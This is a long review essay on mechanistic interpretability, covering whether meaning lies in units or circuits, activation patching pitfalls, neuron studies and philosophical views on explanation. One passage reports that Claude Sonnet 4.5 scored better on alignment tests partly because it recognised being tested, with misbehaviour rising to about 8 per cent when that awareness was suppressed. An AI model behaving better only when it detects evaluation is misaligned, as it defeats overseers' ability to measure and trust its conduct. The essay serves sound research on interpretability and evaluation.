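### Small networks, weak tests and choices of method

The networks in which Méloux and colleagues found so many algorithms had about a dozen neurons and learned one logic gate. Networks trained on four gates had fewer explanations, which suggests that learning a vast number of tasks, as a language model does, could reduce the number further. But language models are also much larger, and the number of explanations grew with network size. Nobody has measured the two effects together at scale, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

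Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The network had 128-neuron layers, but these last few had only three neurons each, so the example shows little about wide layers. For language models, there is so far stronger evidence that a behavior can be attributed to circuits in several locations than that it can be explained by several algorithms.

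The criteria may be too weak. The 24 printed readings support this objection, since patching would eliminate some of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving any component out. They doubt that a preference for simplicity would be enough, because it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation just because it has one extra node. Stricter rules would shorten the list, but they would also have to limit the alignment map to leave only one reading, and Sutter and colleagues found no agreed way to do that. Whether a useful explanation has to be unique is a separate question, more about the purpose of explanations than about circuits.

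Some of the disagreement comes from methods that could be improved. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the discovery method selects any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Under such a lenient test, circuits of very different quality can look equally good.

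A standard method would leave much of the disagreement in place. When Mahale compared only circuits that shared an evaluation metric, the most influential of his choices, 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference. A common standard could also lead laboratories to agree on inaccurate circuits, because those that made the same arbitrary choice would find similar circuits even if the choice was poor.

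Repeating the analysis partly avoids this. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the discovery method several times and keeping the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. These connections are less likely to be accidents of one run. However, they link whole attention heads and MLPs, so they don't show what the neurons and features inside those components mean.

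## Evidence that would decide between units and circuits

An experiment can help decide whether meaning belongs to units or to circuits only if the two views predict different results. The *unit-level hypothesis* is that a researcher can predict what altering a unit will do in a new context from one label that names no other component. The *circuit-level hypothesis* is that these predictions improve substantially only when the researcher also knows the unit's connections.

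To compare them directly, a researcher could alter a unit on many new prompts and record the effects. One group of people or language models would predict each effect from the prompt and the unit's label. Another group would also receive a short description of the unit's connections, such as which components activate it and which ones use its output. The benefit of the extra information is

gain = (error with label − error with label and connections) / (error with label)

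If the connections reduce the error from 10 to 2, the gain is 0.8, which favours the circuit-level hypothesis. If they reduce it only to 9, the gain is 0.1. A gain this small favours the unit-level hypothesis, provided that the label alone already does much better than guessing. If neither group can predict the effects, the result supports neither hypothesis.

The description has to be short because someone with every weight and activation could run the model and predict every effect exactly. Extra text might help only because it clarifies the label, so a control group should receive the connections of a different unit with a similar label.

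The experiments below do not make this comparison in full, but they bear on parts of it. The two hypotheses differ on four simpler tests:

| Test | Unit-level prediction | Circuit-level prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one intervention in many contexts | The label describes the effect every time | The effect depends on what other components are doing |
| Resample the unit as well as zeroing it | A value from text with different content changes the output as the label implies | The same new value has different effects, depending on the rest of the circuit |
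| Try new prompts | The effect recurs wherever the label applies | The effect recurs only where the same circuit is at work |
| Block one outgoing path at a time | One label covers the effects along every path | Different paths need different descriptions |

### One intervention in many contexts

A simple score for how far a unit's effects agree is

consistency = (squared length of the mean effect) / (mean squared length of the effects)

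Suppose a researcher amplifies a unit in two contexts and records the change in two logits in each. If the effects are (4, 0) and (3, 1), their mean is (3.5, 0.5), which has a squared length of 12.5. The squared lengths of the two effects are 16 and 10, with a mean of 13, so the consistency is 12.5 / 13, or 0.96. If the effects are (4, 0) and (0, 4), their mean is (2, 2), which has a squared length of 8. Each effect has a squared length of 16, so the consistency is 8 / 16, or 0.5.

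A score of 0.5 is low here, although it may look like partial agreement. Effects that are equal in size and perpendicular show no agreement, and they score 1/n across n contexts, which is 0.5 for two contexts and 0.016 for 64. Scores are therefore comparable only when the number of contexts is the same.

Differences in the strength of the effects also lower the score. Effects of (1, 0) and (4, 0) have the same direction but a consistency of only 0.74. Dividing each effect by the change in the unit's activation would correct for this if the effects differed only because the unit was more active in one context.

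A low consistency score doesn't rule out a functional label such as "copy what followed earlier". If the two recorded logits are those of "apple" and "car", a copying unit's effect might be (4, 0) when "apple" is the word to copy and (0, 4) when "car" is. If the researcher instead records the logit of the word to be copied first and the other word's logit second, both effects are (4, 0) and the consistency is 1. The label doesn't refer to any other component, so the rarity of single reusable directions in Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis does not refute the unit-level hypothesis.

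The researcher has to choose this second way of recording the effects before seeing them, because afterwards it is almost always possible to find some rule that fits. The circuit-level hypothesis gains support if the only rule that works on new prompts refers to another component, for example "raises whichever word a certain attention head has found".

High scores can also be misleading. If a model depends on a unit having roughly its usual activation, setting the unit to zero might do similar damage whatever the text is about.

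### Zeroing and resampling the same neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found what seems to be a case of this kind. The paper is a single-author preprint about small models, but its checks are unusually thorough.

In the first of two studies, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz measured the margin, the logit of the correct option's letter minus the logit of the other option's letter. From two layers, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that lowered the margin when set to zero, and changed them only at the last token of the prompt.

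Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect of zeroing a group of neurons was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing each one alone. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24 per cent. These results could easily be mistaken for evidence that the neurons store knowledge about capitals.

But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1 per cent or less. The activations hardly differed between questions. Their median size was 2.53, and the median deviation from a neuron's average on other questions was 0.12. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

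The neurons therefore seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs in order to answer, and the experiment gives no reason to label any of them "Paris". All the replacement values came from questions of the same type, so the neurons might still carry information that those questions share, such as the fact that the prompt offers two options. Replacing their activations with values from ordinary prose would test that.

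### How many of the neurons are necessary

The second study, by Yavuz, started from an essay by Goodfire, an interpretability company. In the essay, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain's name. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons left that probability at 0.91. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a result requires, but used smaller models and different neurons, so the study does not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

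Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" takes two steps, identifying Simba and then Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and tested each of three models on the 10 or 11 it could answer well enough. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked the intermediate step, such as Simba, above the correct answer.

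Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons, including the empty subset. Two subsets are disjoint if they share no neurons.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions with disjoint subsets that each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
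| Median loss of margin on the group's own question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Median loss of margin on other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

A loss above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the intermediate step. Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer.

In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, at least two disjoint subsets of neurons were each enough to flip the answer. Duplicate mechanisms could explain this, but so could simple addition. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so three disjoint subsets would work. If the margin is 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and no two subsets of eight can be disjoint. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so the difference comes only from the model's initial confidence.

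The results fit this explanation fairly well. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the initial margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and describes the finding as exploratory. Yavuz also identified the disjoint subsets from the margin, without checking that the model would write the intermediate answer.

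Adding up the neurons' separate effects, with a small correction for scale, explained 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets, and only about 1 per cent of pairs clearly interacted. This slightly favours the unit-level hypothesis, since each neuron's contribution depended little on which of the other 11 Yavuz had patched. However, the selection method favoured neurons with strong individual effects and could miss neurons that work only in combination. The additive model also used measured effects instead of labels, so its success does not show that a neuron's label could predict its effect.

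### Transfer to new prompts

The neurons that Yavuz selected for one question had similar effects on rephrasings of it, but much weaker effects on other questions. Both the circuit-level and the unit-level hypotheses predict this. Under the unit-level hypothesis, a neuron that means "Simba" wherever it is active should have little effect on a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands.

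A better test would keep Simba as the intermediate step and change the rest of the question, for example by asking for the mother of the main character of *The Lion King*. If the neurons carry "Simba" as reusable information, patching them should push the model towards "Simba" here too. If patching has this effect only for the question about the killer, the neurons' label would have to include that question's circuit. Yavuz's rephrasings keep both steps the same, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

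It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from information about Simba. Copying the neurons' activations from a different two-step question, unrelated to the correct intermediate step, still removed a median of 85 to 92 per cent of the margin, so much of the effect may be disruption of the original answer. Copying them from the matching simple question also raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1, so it did more than disrupt the original answer.

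Transfer alone can't show what a unit means. In the capitals study, the nearly constant neurons transferred very well to new questions, apparently because they had little to do with the questions' content.

### Interventions that activate dormant pathways

A patch can have exactly the effect that a label predicts by using a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network with one input, three hidden units and one output:

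h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input, and the information travels through h₃. The unit h₁ does not affect the output, so it is *causally disconnected*. The unit h₂ is *dormant*, since it could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. The researcher could instead patch along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, which is the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two states differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is again 5.

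The difference between the inputs appears in h₁, which has no effect, and the patch transfers it to h₂, which normally doesn't change. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the diagonal carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired answer. They took each patch from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, aiming to make the model prefer the wrong name. The table gives the percentage by which the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100 per cent, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

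| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in one MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole residual stream after that layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in that residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a new route for information about the order of the names. The MLP has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions inside it are causally disconnected. A training method therefore has many ways to combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

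They regard the direction in the residual stream as a success, and also tested it in other ways. Removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore reduced its effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. Doing the same to the direction in the MLP reduced its effect from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They point out that natural activations also vary along disconnected directions, so even an accurate direction will often have a disconnected part. They show that the test can reject a correct direction by applying it to h₃ in the small network. They calculate that without the disconnected part, the patch raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

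This calculation is weaker than it looks because it omits the usual step of rescaling the remaining part of the direction to length 1. With that step, the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 under the rescaled test. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with a single output, and the example is little evidence of whether the test works in GPT-2.

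Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They think a patch that changes only 4.2 per cent of predictions has failed to find anything relevant, since GPT-2 is right more than 90 per cent of the time. They note that if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for that name falls by about half but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference because several components often contribute to one signal, and three effects of this size would together change the answer. For a second task, recalling facts, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably reply that many directions could pass such a test without generalising to any other fact.

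Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported dormant pathway as a discovery about the model's hidden causal structure, which fairly describes what the weights make possible. But a unit-level label should also hold in ordinary use, and information about the order of the names does not normally affect the answer through this MLP in the way the patch suggests. The −8 per cent for the whole MLP is better evidence about ordinary use than the 46.7 per cent for one direction.

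### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general method. For any learned direction, they patch the whole activation vector at the same place and use the effect as a reference. Patching the whole vector involves no training, so the training method cannot inflate the result.

They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the MLP that Makelov and colleagues studied, patching one direction had an effect of 46.7 per cent and patching the whole vector had an effect of −8 per cent, so the effect of everything else would be about −55 per cent if the approximation holds there. Patching the accepted direction in the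 residual stream also had a larger effect than patching the whole vector there, by 17 percentage points, so a larger effect does not by itself prove that a patch has used a dormant pathway.

Changing a direction can have a larger effect than changing the whole input, and the size of this excess depends largely on how researchers train the direction. The usual training for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects. On a task about film reviews, it found a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B whose effect was three times that of changing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A larger effect alone is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the labelled concept.

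Their approximation applies to perpendicular parts of a vector and may not hold for SAE features, but patching the whole vector is still a useful reference for those features.

A researcher can also block paths to see which ones carry an effect. If the unit-level hypothesis is right, the label "France" should explain what a unit does along every path. For example, the unit might make "Paris" more likely along one path and French words more likely along another. If its effect along some path has nothing to do with France, the label doesn't explain that effect, and an accurate description of the unit has to say which path it covers.

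Tanyel and Ayvaz blocked one kind of path by holding all later attention patterns fixed. This left about 90 per cent of the effect of patching the whole vector. But patching along learned directions also changed the output at places where patching the whole vector had no significant effect, and these changes depended largely on attention. Measuring only the effects on the output would not have shown that the two kinds of patch used different routes. Blocking a path can also make it look less important than it is if later components compensate. Yavuz cites earlier work that found backup attention heads, which take over when researchers ablate the usual ones.

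Patches can also put a model into a state that no ordinary text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though both original points are on its edge. Grant, Han and colleagues found such departures from normal activations with DAS, SAE reconstructions and patches along an average difference.

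Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel out the unusual part of an activation, that part cannot affect a claim about the layer's output, though it may still affect a claim about individual weights. Other departures activate hidden pathways and may confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues suggest adding a term to the DAS training loss that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without lowering the intervention's accuracy.

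### Models whose mechanisms are known

All these tests would be easier to trust if researchers first tried them on a model whose units had known roles. *Tracr* (2023) provides such models by translating human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer. If the program has a variable for the number of items in a list, the researcher knows where that variable is and how the model uses it, so any different label from an interpretability method is incorrect.

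However, compiled weights differ from trained weights. *Tracr* acknowledges limits in efficiency, realism and the programs it can express, and says that people are unlikely to compile full language models.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides models that fall between compiled and ordinary ones. It contains 85 transformers trained to carry out the circuits of *Tracr* programs, plus one trained on a simplified version of GPT-2's indirect object circuit. Training continued until interchange interventions on the circuit's variables always had the right effect on the validation data. Interventions on components outside the circuit also had to leave the output unchanged, so no other component has a detectable role of its own.

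This makes *InterpBench* well suited to checking whether a discovery method finds the intended circuit, or whether a label predicts a unit's effects. But nobody trains ordinary language models to keep one behaviour inside one circuit, so a method that succeeds on *InterpBench* may fail where several components share a task. The indirect object model is also small, with only six layers of four attention heads each. Even a perfect interchange score may not identify a single correct algorithm, since several algorithms had perfect scores in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. Failure on *InterpBench* is more informative than success, because a method that cannot recover a mechanism there is unlikely to recover one in an ordinary language model.

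Another approach is to train a language model on ordinary text while forcing most of its weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) found that the circuits for simple tasks in such models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text about equally well. Ablating a circuit's few components severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

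The two hypotheses are closer than usual in a weight-sparse model. If a neuron has only three connections, a description of all of them is only a little longer than a label. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains single weights, each of which is one connection. It does so for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, but not in dense models, including Pythia-70m. Single connections may therefore have short explanations because of how researchers trained the sparse models.

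Even in weight-sparse models, a readable circuit may not match the model's real computation. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence of this mismatch. It also finds that circuit size depends on the ablation method. Setting the excluded activations to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, which was the method Gao and colleagues used.

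Large commercial models are unlikely to be trained this way. OpenAI's post about *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes such models as extremely expensive to train and run, and the conference abstract reports that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model together with an existing dense one, and added "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other. A researcher could then find a unit's role in the sparse model and test whether altering the matching direction in the dense model has the same effect. If it did, the dense model itself would provide evidence for that role.

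### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers match each claim to the type of evidence it requires. They use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence of one type does not establish a claim of a later type. Applied to units and circuits, the scheme gives the following matches:

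| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The label describes when the unit is active | Correct predictions on new text |
| Altering the unit changes a behaviour | Interventions on a stated set of prompts |
| Without the unit, the output on this prompt would have been different | A counterfactual test that specifies what stays fixed |
| This is the circuit for the behaviour | Interventions, and tests that rule out other circuits of a stated kind |

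In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to be stronger than the evidence supported. For example, researchers may show through patching that a component affects an answer, then write that it "encodes" a concept or belongs to "the" circuit. The proportion depends on how strongly one reads such words, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable experiments.

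Some researchers consider counterfactual evidence exceptionally hard to obtain. The problem is partly easier for neural networks than for patients in a medical trial, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one unit changed. But the researcher still has to decide what to change it to. In Yavuz's capitals study, zeroing the 12 neurons suggests that the model would have been less confident without them, while resampling their activations suggests that it would have been just as confident. A claim about what would have happened without a unit therefore needs to specify what replaces the unit's activation.

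The evidence needed also depends on what someone wants to do with the model. According to Joshi and colleagues, editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying individual elements, while steering may require only a group of directions that together contain the concept. So features that change with the random seed may be good enough for steering if they span the same region each time, but they would be a poor basis for editing a single fact.

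## Whether there must be one correct meaning

Steering and editing a model may call for different descriptions of the same unit, and researchers disagree about whether one of them must be the correct one. Realists about features think a network has one true decomposition into parts, which better methods will find. Circuit holists think meaning belongs to a whole mechanism. Pluralists accept several correct descriptions, each suited to a different question. Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the model.

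### The strong feature hypothesis

Williams and colleagues find realism in Sharkey and colleagues' phrase "carving neural networks at their joints", which suggests that networks have natural divisions before anyone looks for them. The most ambitious version of this realism, the *strong feature hypothesis*, holds that a network represents everything it computes as directions in activation space, each with a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of features would then describe the model completely, and researchers could check each entry for danger.

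The best argument for realism is that the search for features has worked. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders receive no list of human concepts, yet they find features for California that change a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". In one GPT-2 experiment, about half of the features recurred in nearly every training run. This is good evidence that networks represent some things as directions, but it does not show that they represent everything this way.

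There are several reasons to doubt the stronger claim. It is unclear which concepts count as single ones, since "dog" could be one feature or a separate feature for each breed. A larger catalogue of features is not always better, because a large enough autoencoder could give every training example its own feature and explain nothing. A system may also know something without having a unit for it. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may rank one move above another because a search through long sequences of moves gave the first a higher expected value, in which case no single unit contains the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge *tacit*. Language models are not known to run searches of this kind, so the example shows only that a complete catalogue of features could miss something important.

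The hypothesis is also hard to test. If nobody can label a direction, it may have a meaning that people have no concept for, or it may not be a real unit. Some representations also seem to need more than one dimension. A realist can widen the definition of "feature" to include them, but each such change makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

A more cautious realist could expect the true decomposition to lie at another level. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating the choice between neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across conditions. It cites work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. The regions that unstable SAE features share across random seeds may be another example of such stability.

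Better methods might also remove some of the arbitrariness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe autoencoders that minimise *description length*, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down, rather than the number of active features, as ordinary ones do. In the example of three colours and three shapes, suppose all nine combinations are equally common. Naming a colour and a shape separately takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, or about 3.17 bits, the same as naming one of the nine combinations. But a dictionary of six features is shorter than one of nine, so minimising description length favours separate units for "blue" and "square", while the sparsity penalty favours combined ones.

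Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this change makes the features unique. But the dictionary with the best score may not be the one the network uses, and they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure simplicity.

### Meaning as use in a mechanism

Suppose a network repeats an operation five times and one unit counts the repetitions. The count need not correspond to anything in the input or output, so a researcher who collects text that activates the unit may find no pattern. But someone who understands the whole procedure can label the unit at once. This example is perhaps the best argument for circuit holism, whose supporters adapt Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. They can also argue that labelling a unit "Arabic" does not explain how the network recognises Arabic, because a unit that checks for Arabic letters and one that responds to Arabic grammar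 could have the same label.

The counter does not quite establish the holists' conclusion, because "the number of repetitions so far" is a unit-level label, like the count in the XOR network, even if a researcher needs the circuit to find it. Another objection to strict holism is that it implies no two trained networks would share any meanings.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) makes a stronger case for looking beyond single units. If a model's features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", either as a goal or as a description of someone else's goal. No list of active concepts is enough to distinguish these possibilities. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to identify *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting that something is the case, and to record them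 over time in a "thought log".

Chalmers models this on *radical interpretation*, the project of working out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of it in advance. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. In Chalmers's version for AI, the interpreter has the network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. The environment matters because, on most theories, a system's internal facts alone don't make its word for water refer to H₂O.

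The interpreter also needs a theory of which of these facts determine content. Chalmers groups the main principles under *information* (what a state correlates with) and *use* (what it causes). These correspond closely to input and output readings. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition, and theories based on use often leave many indeterminacies, so philosophers increasingly combine the two. If a combined theory still allowed two interpretations, further measurements of the network would not help, because the interpreter already has all the computational facts.

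### Several correct descriptions

Chalmers calls himself an explanatory pluralist. He thinks we can often predict a system's actions better from an account of its algorithm than from an account of its goals, but that an account of its goals can give reasons and reveal patterns that the algorithmic account would leave out.

Williams and colleagues defend pluralism by comparison with the life sciences, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it mirrors the network's "real" structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree. In their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts people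 already have and on what they want to do. Someone making a crude intervention needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee a model's performance.

Pluralism is convincing for descriptions at different levels, because they don't contradict each other. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also mention a case in which two research groups proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model on an algorithmic task, though both explanations seemed valid. Pluralism alone gives no guidance on how to handle that conflict.

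### Explanations judged by their uses

A pragmatist might reply that both explanations are acceptable if both are useful, a position Méloux and colleagues describe as one response to their own results. They suggest that it helps with the dispute about dormant pathways, because a direction found by distributed alignment search can be useful for predicting and controlling a model even if it misrepresents the model's usual mechanism.

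In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team instead measures progress by *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests chosen to track a practical goal. The paper's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0 per cent, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

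The best argument for pragmatism is that incomplete explanations like this one are already useful, while complete ones still seem far away. One commenter on the team's post objected that judging research by its expected uses may discourage the most important work, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

### Two readings that differ on an unseen input

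The hardest case for pluralism is a pair of readings that fit everything observed so far but disagree about an input nobody has tried. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) takes an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus":

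x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. A small network can have a similar problem:

h = ReLU(x₁ − 56)

y = x₁ + x₂ − 10h

Suppose a researcher tests all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and the output y is always the correct sum. The unit h is 0 for every pair, so zeroing it or patching in its value from another tested pair changes nothing. Both "the network adds its inputs" and "the network adds its inputs if the first is at most 56" fit this evidence. But for the inputs 68 and 57, h is 12, so y is 125 − 120, or 5.

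A pluralist can't accept both readings as answers to different questions, because they give different answers to the same question about 68 and 57. A sensible fix is to accept several descriptions only if they agree wherever they make predictions about the same thing. But applying this rule requires finding out which descriptions agree on untested inputs.

Kripke's deeper question was what fact makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57. Running the network shows that its output is 5, but not whether 5 is a mistake. Someone who trained the network to add would call 5 a mistake, while someone describing the function it computes would not. These two descriptions agree about every output, so a pluralist can accept both.

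A disagreement similar to the first has arisen over a language model. Chalmers discusses 2022 work by Meng and colleagues, who edited the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see it. The edit may have changed what the model represents about the tower's location, or it may have made "Rome" more likely after mentions of the Eiffel Tower. Both readings fit these outputs. However, the edited model did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which counts against the first reading, or at least against a robust version of it.

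Such differences usually matter even to a pragmatist, because people usually want an explanation in order to predict what a model will do on inputs they haven't tested. For inputs they have already tested, a list of recorded outputs would be just as useful. In the Claude example, the subtracted direction might carry only the information that the model is being tested, or it might also carry some of the model's general tendency to behave well. Either could explain why misaligned behaviour rose to 8 per cent in the tests. But if the direction carries both, subtracting it would make the model behave worse than it does in ordinary use, and 8 per cent would overestimate how often it misbehaves there.

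The DeepMind team's proxy tasks rely on unseen inputs. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data because people could interpret them. This was largely false, and the team learned more from that failure than from measuring how well autoencoders reconstruct activations.

### Choosing before the test

Researchers cannot try every prompt, so they need reasons to prefer one reading before they find an input that distinguishes it from the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for these reasons in *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish *accuracy*, the probability an explanation assigns to the data already available, from *fruitfulness*, the probability it assigns to data that nobody had when it was proposed. The two readings of the adding network have the same accuracy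 on the 3,249 pairs but differ in fruitfulness.

Another virtue is being *hard to vary*. An explanation E has this virtue if no small edit to it would raise the score

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Both readings predict the tested outputs with certainty, so the first term is log 1, or 0. If "it adds its inputs" takes 10 bits to write and the version with an exception takes 30, their scores are −10 and −30. Simple addition therefore scores higher, even though it is the wrong reading of this network. Simplicity can still help us guess which reading is right, since most exceptions that someone could invent will be absent from most networks.

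The score also does not guarantee a single best explanation. It compares an explanation only with similar ones, so two very different explanations could both be hard to vary. Complexity also depends on the available vocabulary, and quus would be short to describe in a language that had a word for it. The score is more useful for identifying explanations that are too flexible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that some SAE features have little effect on a model's output, so their activations are effectively free parameters.

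In the approach they favour most, *compact proofs*, a researcher uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model across a whole range of inputs, including unseen ones. Running the model on every input would also prove this, so a good explanation gives a strong guarantee with much less computation. For the adding network, nobody could prove that y is always the correct sum for numbers up to 99, and tracing why the proof fails would lead back to h. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees like these for much larger models.

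### The comparison with mechanics

Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is even achievable, and compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics. These posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x, velocity v and momentum p, the two versions start from

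L = ½mv² − ½kx²

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

The Lagrangian rule, d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x, gives m dv/dt = −kx. The Hamiltonian rules, dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x, give v = p/m and dp/dt = −kx. Replacing p with mv in the last equation gives the Lagrangian result. The two versions therefore agree for every starting position and velocity, including untested ones, and a physicist can use whichever makes a problem easier.

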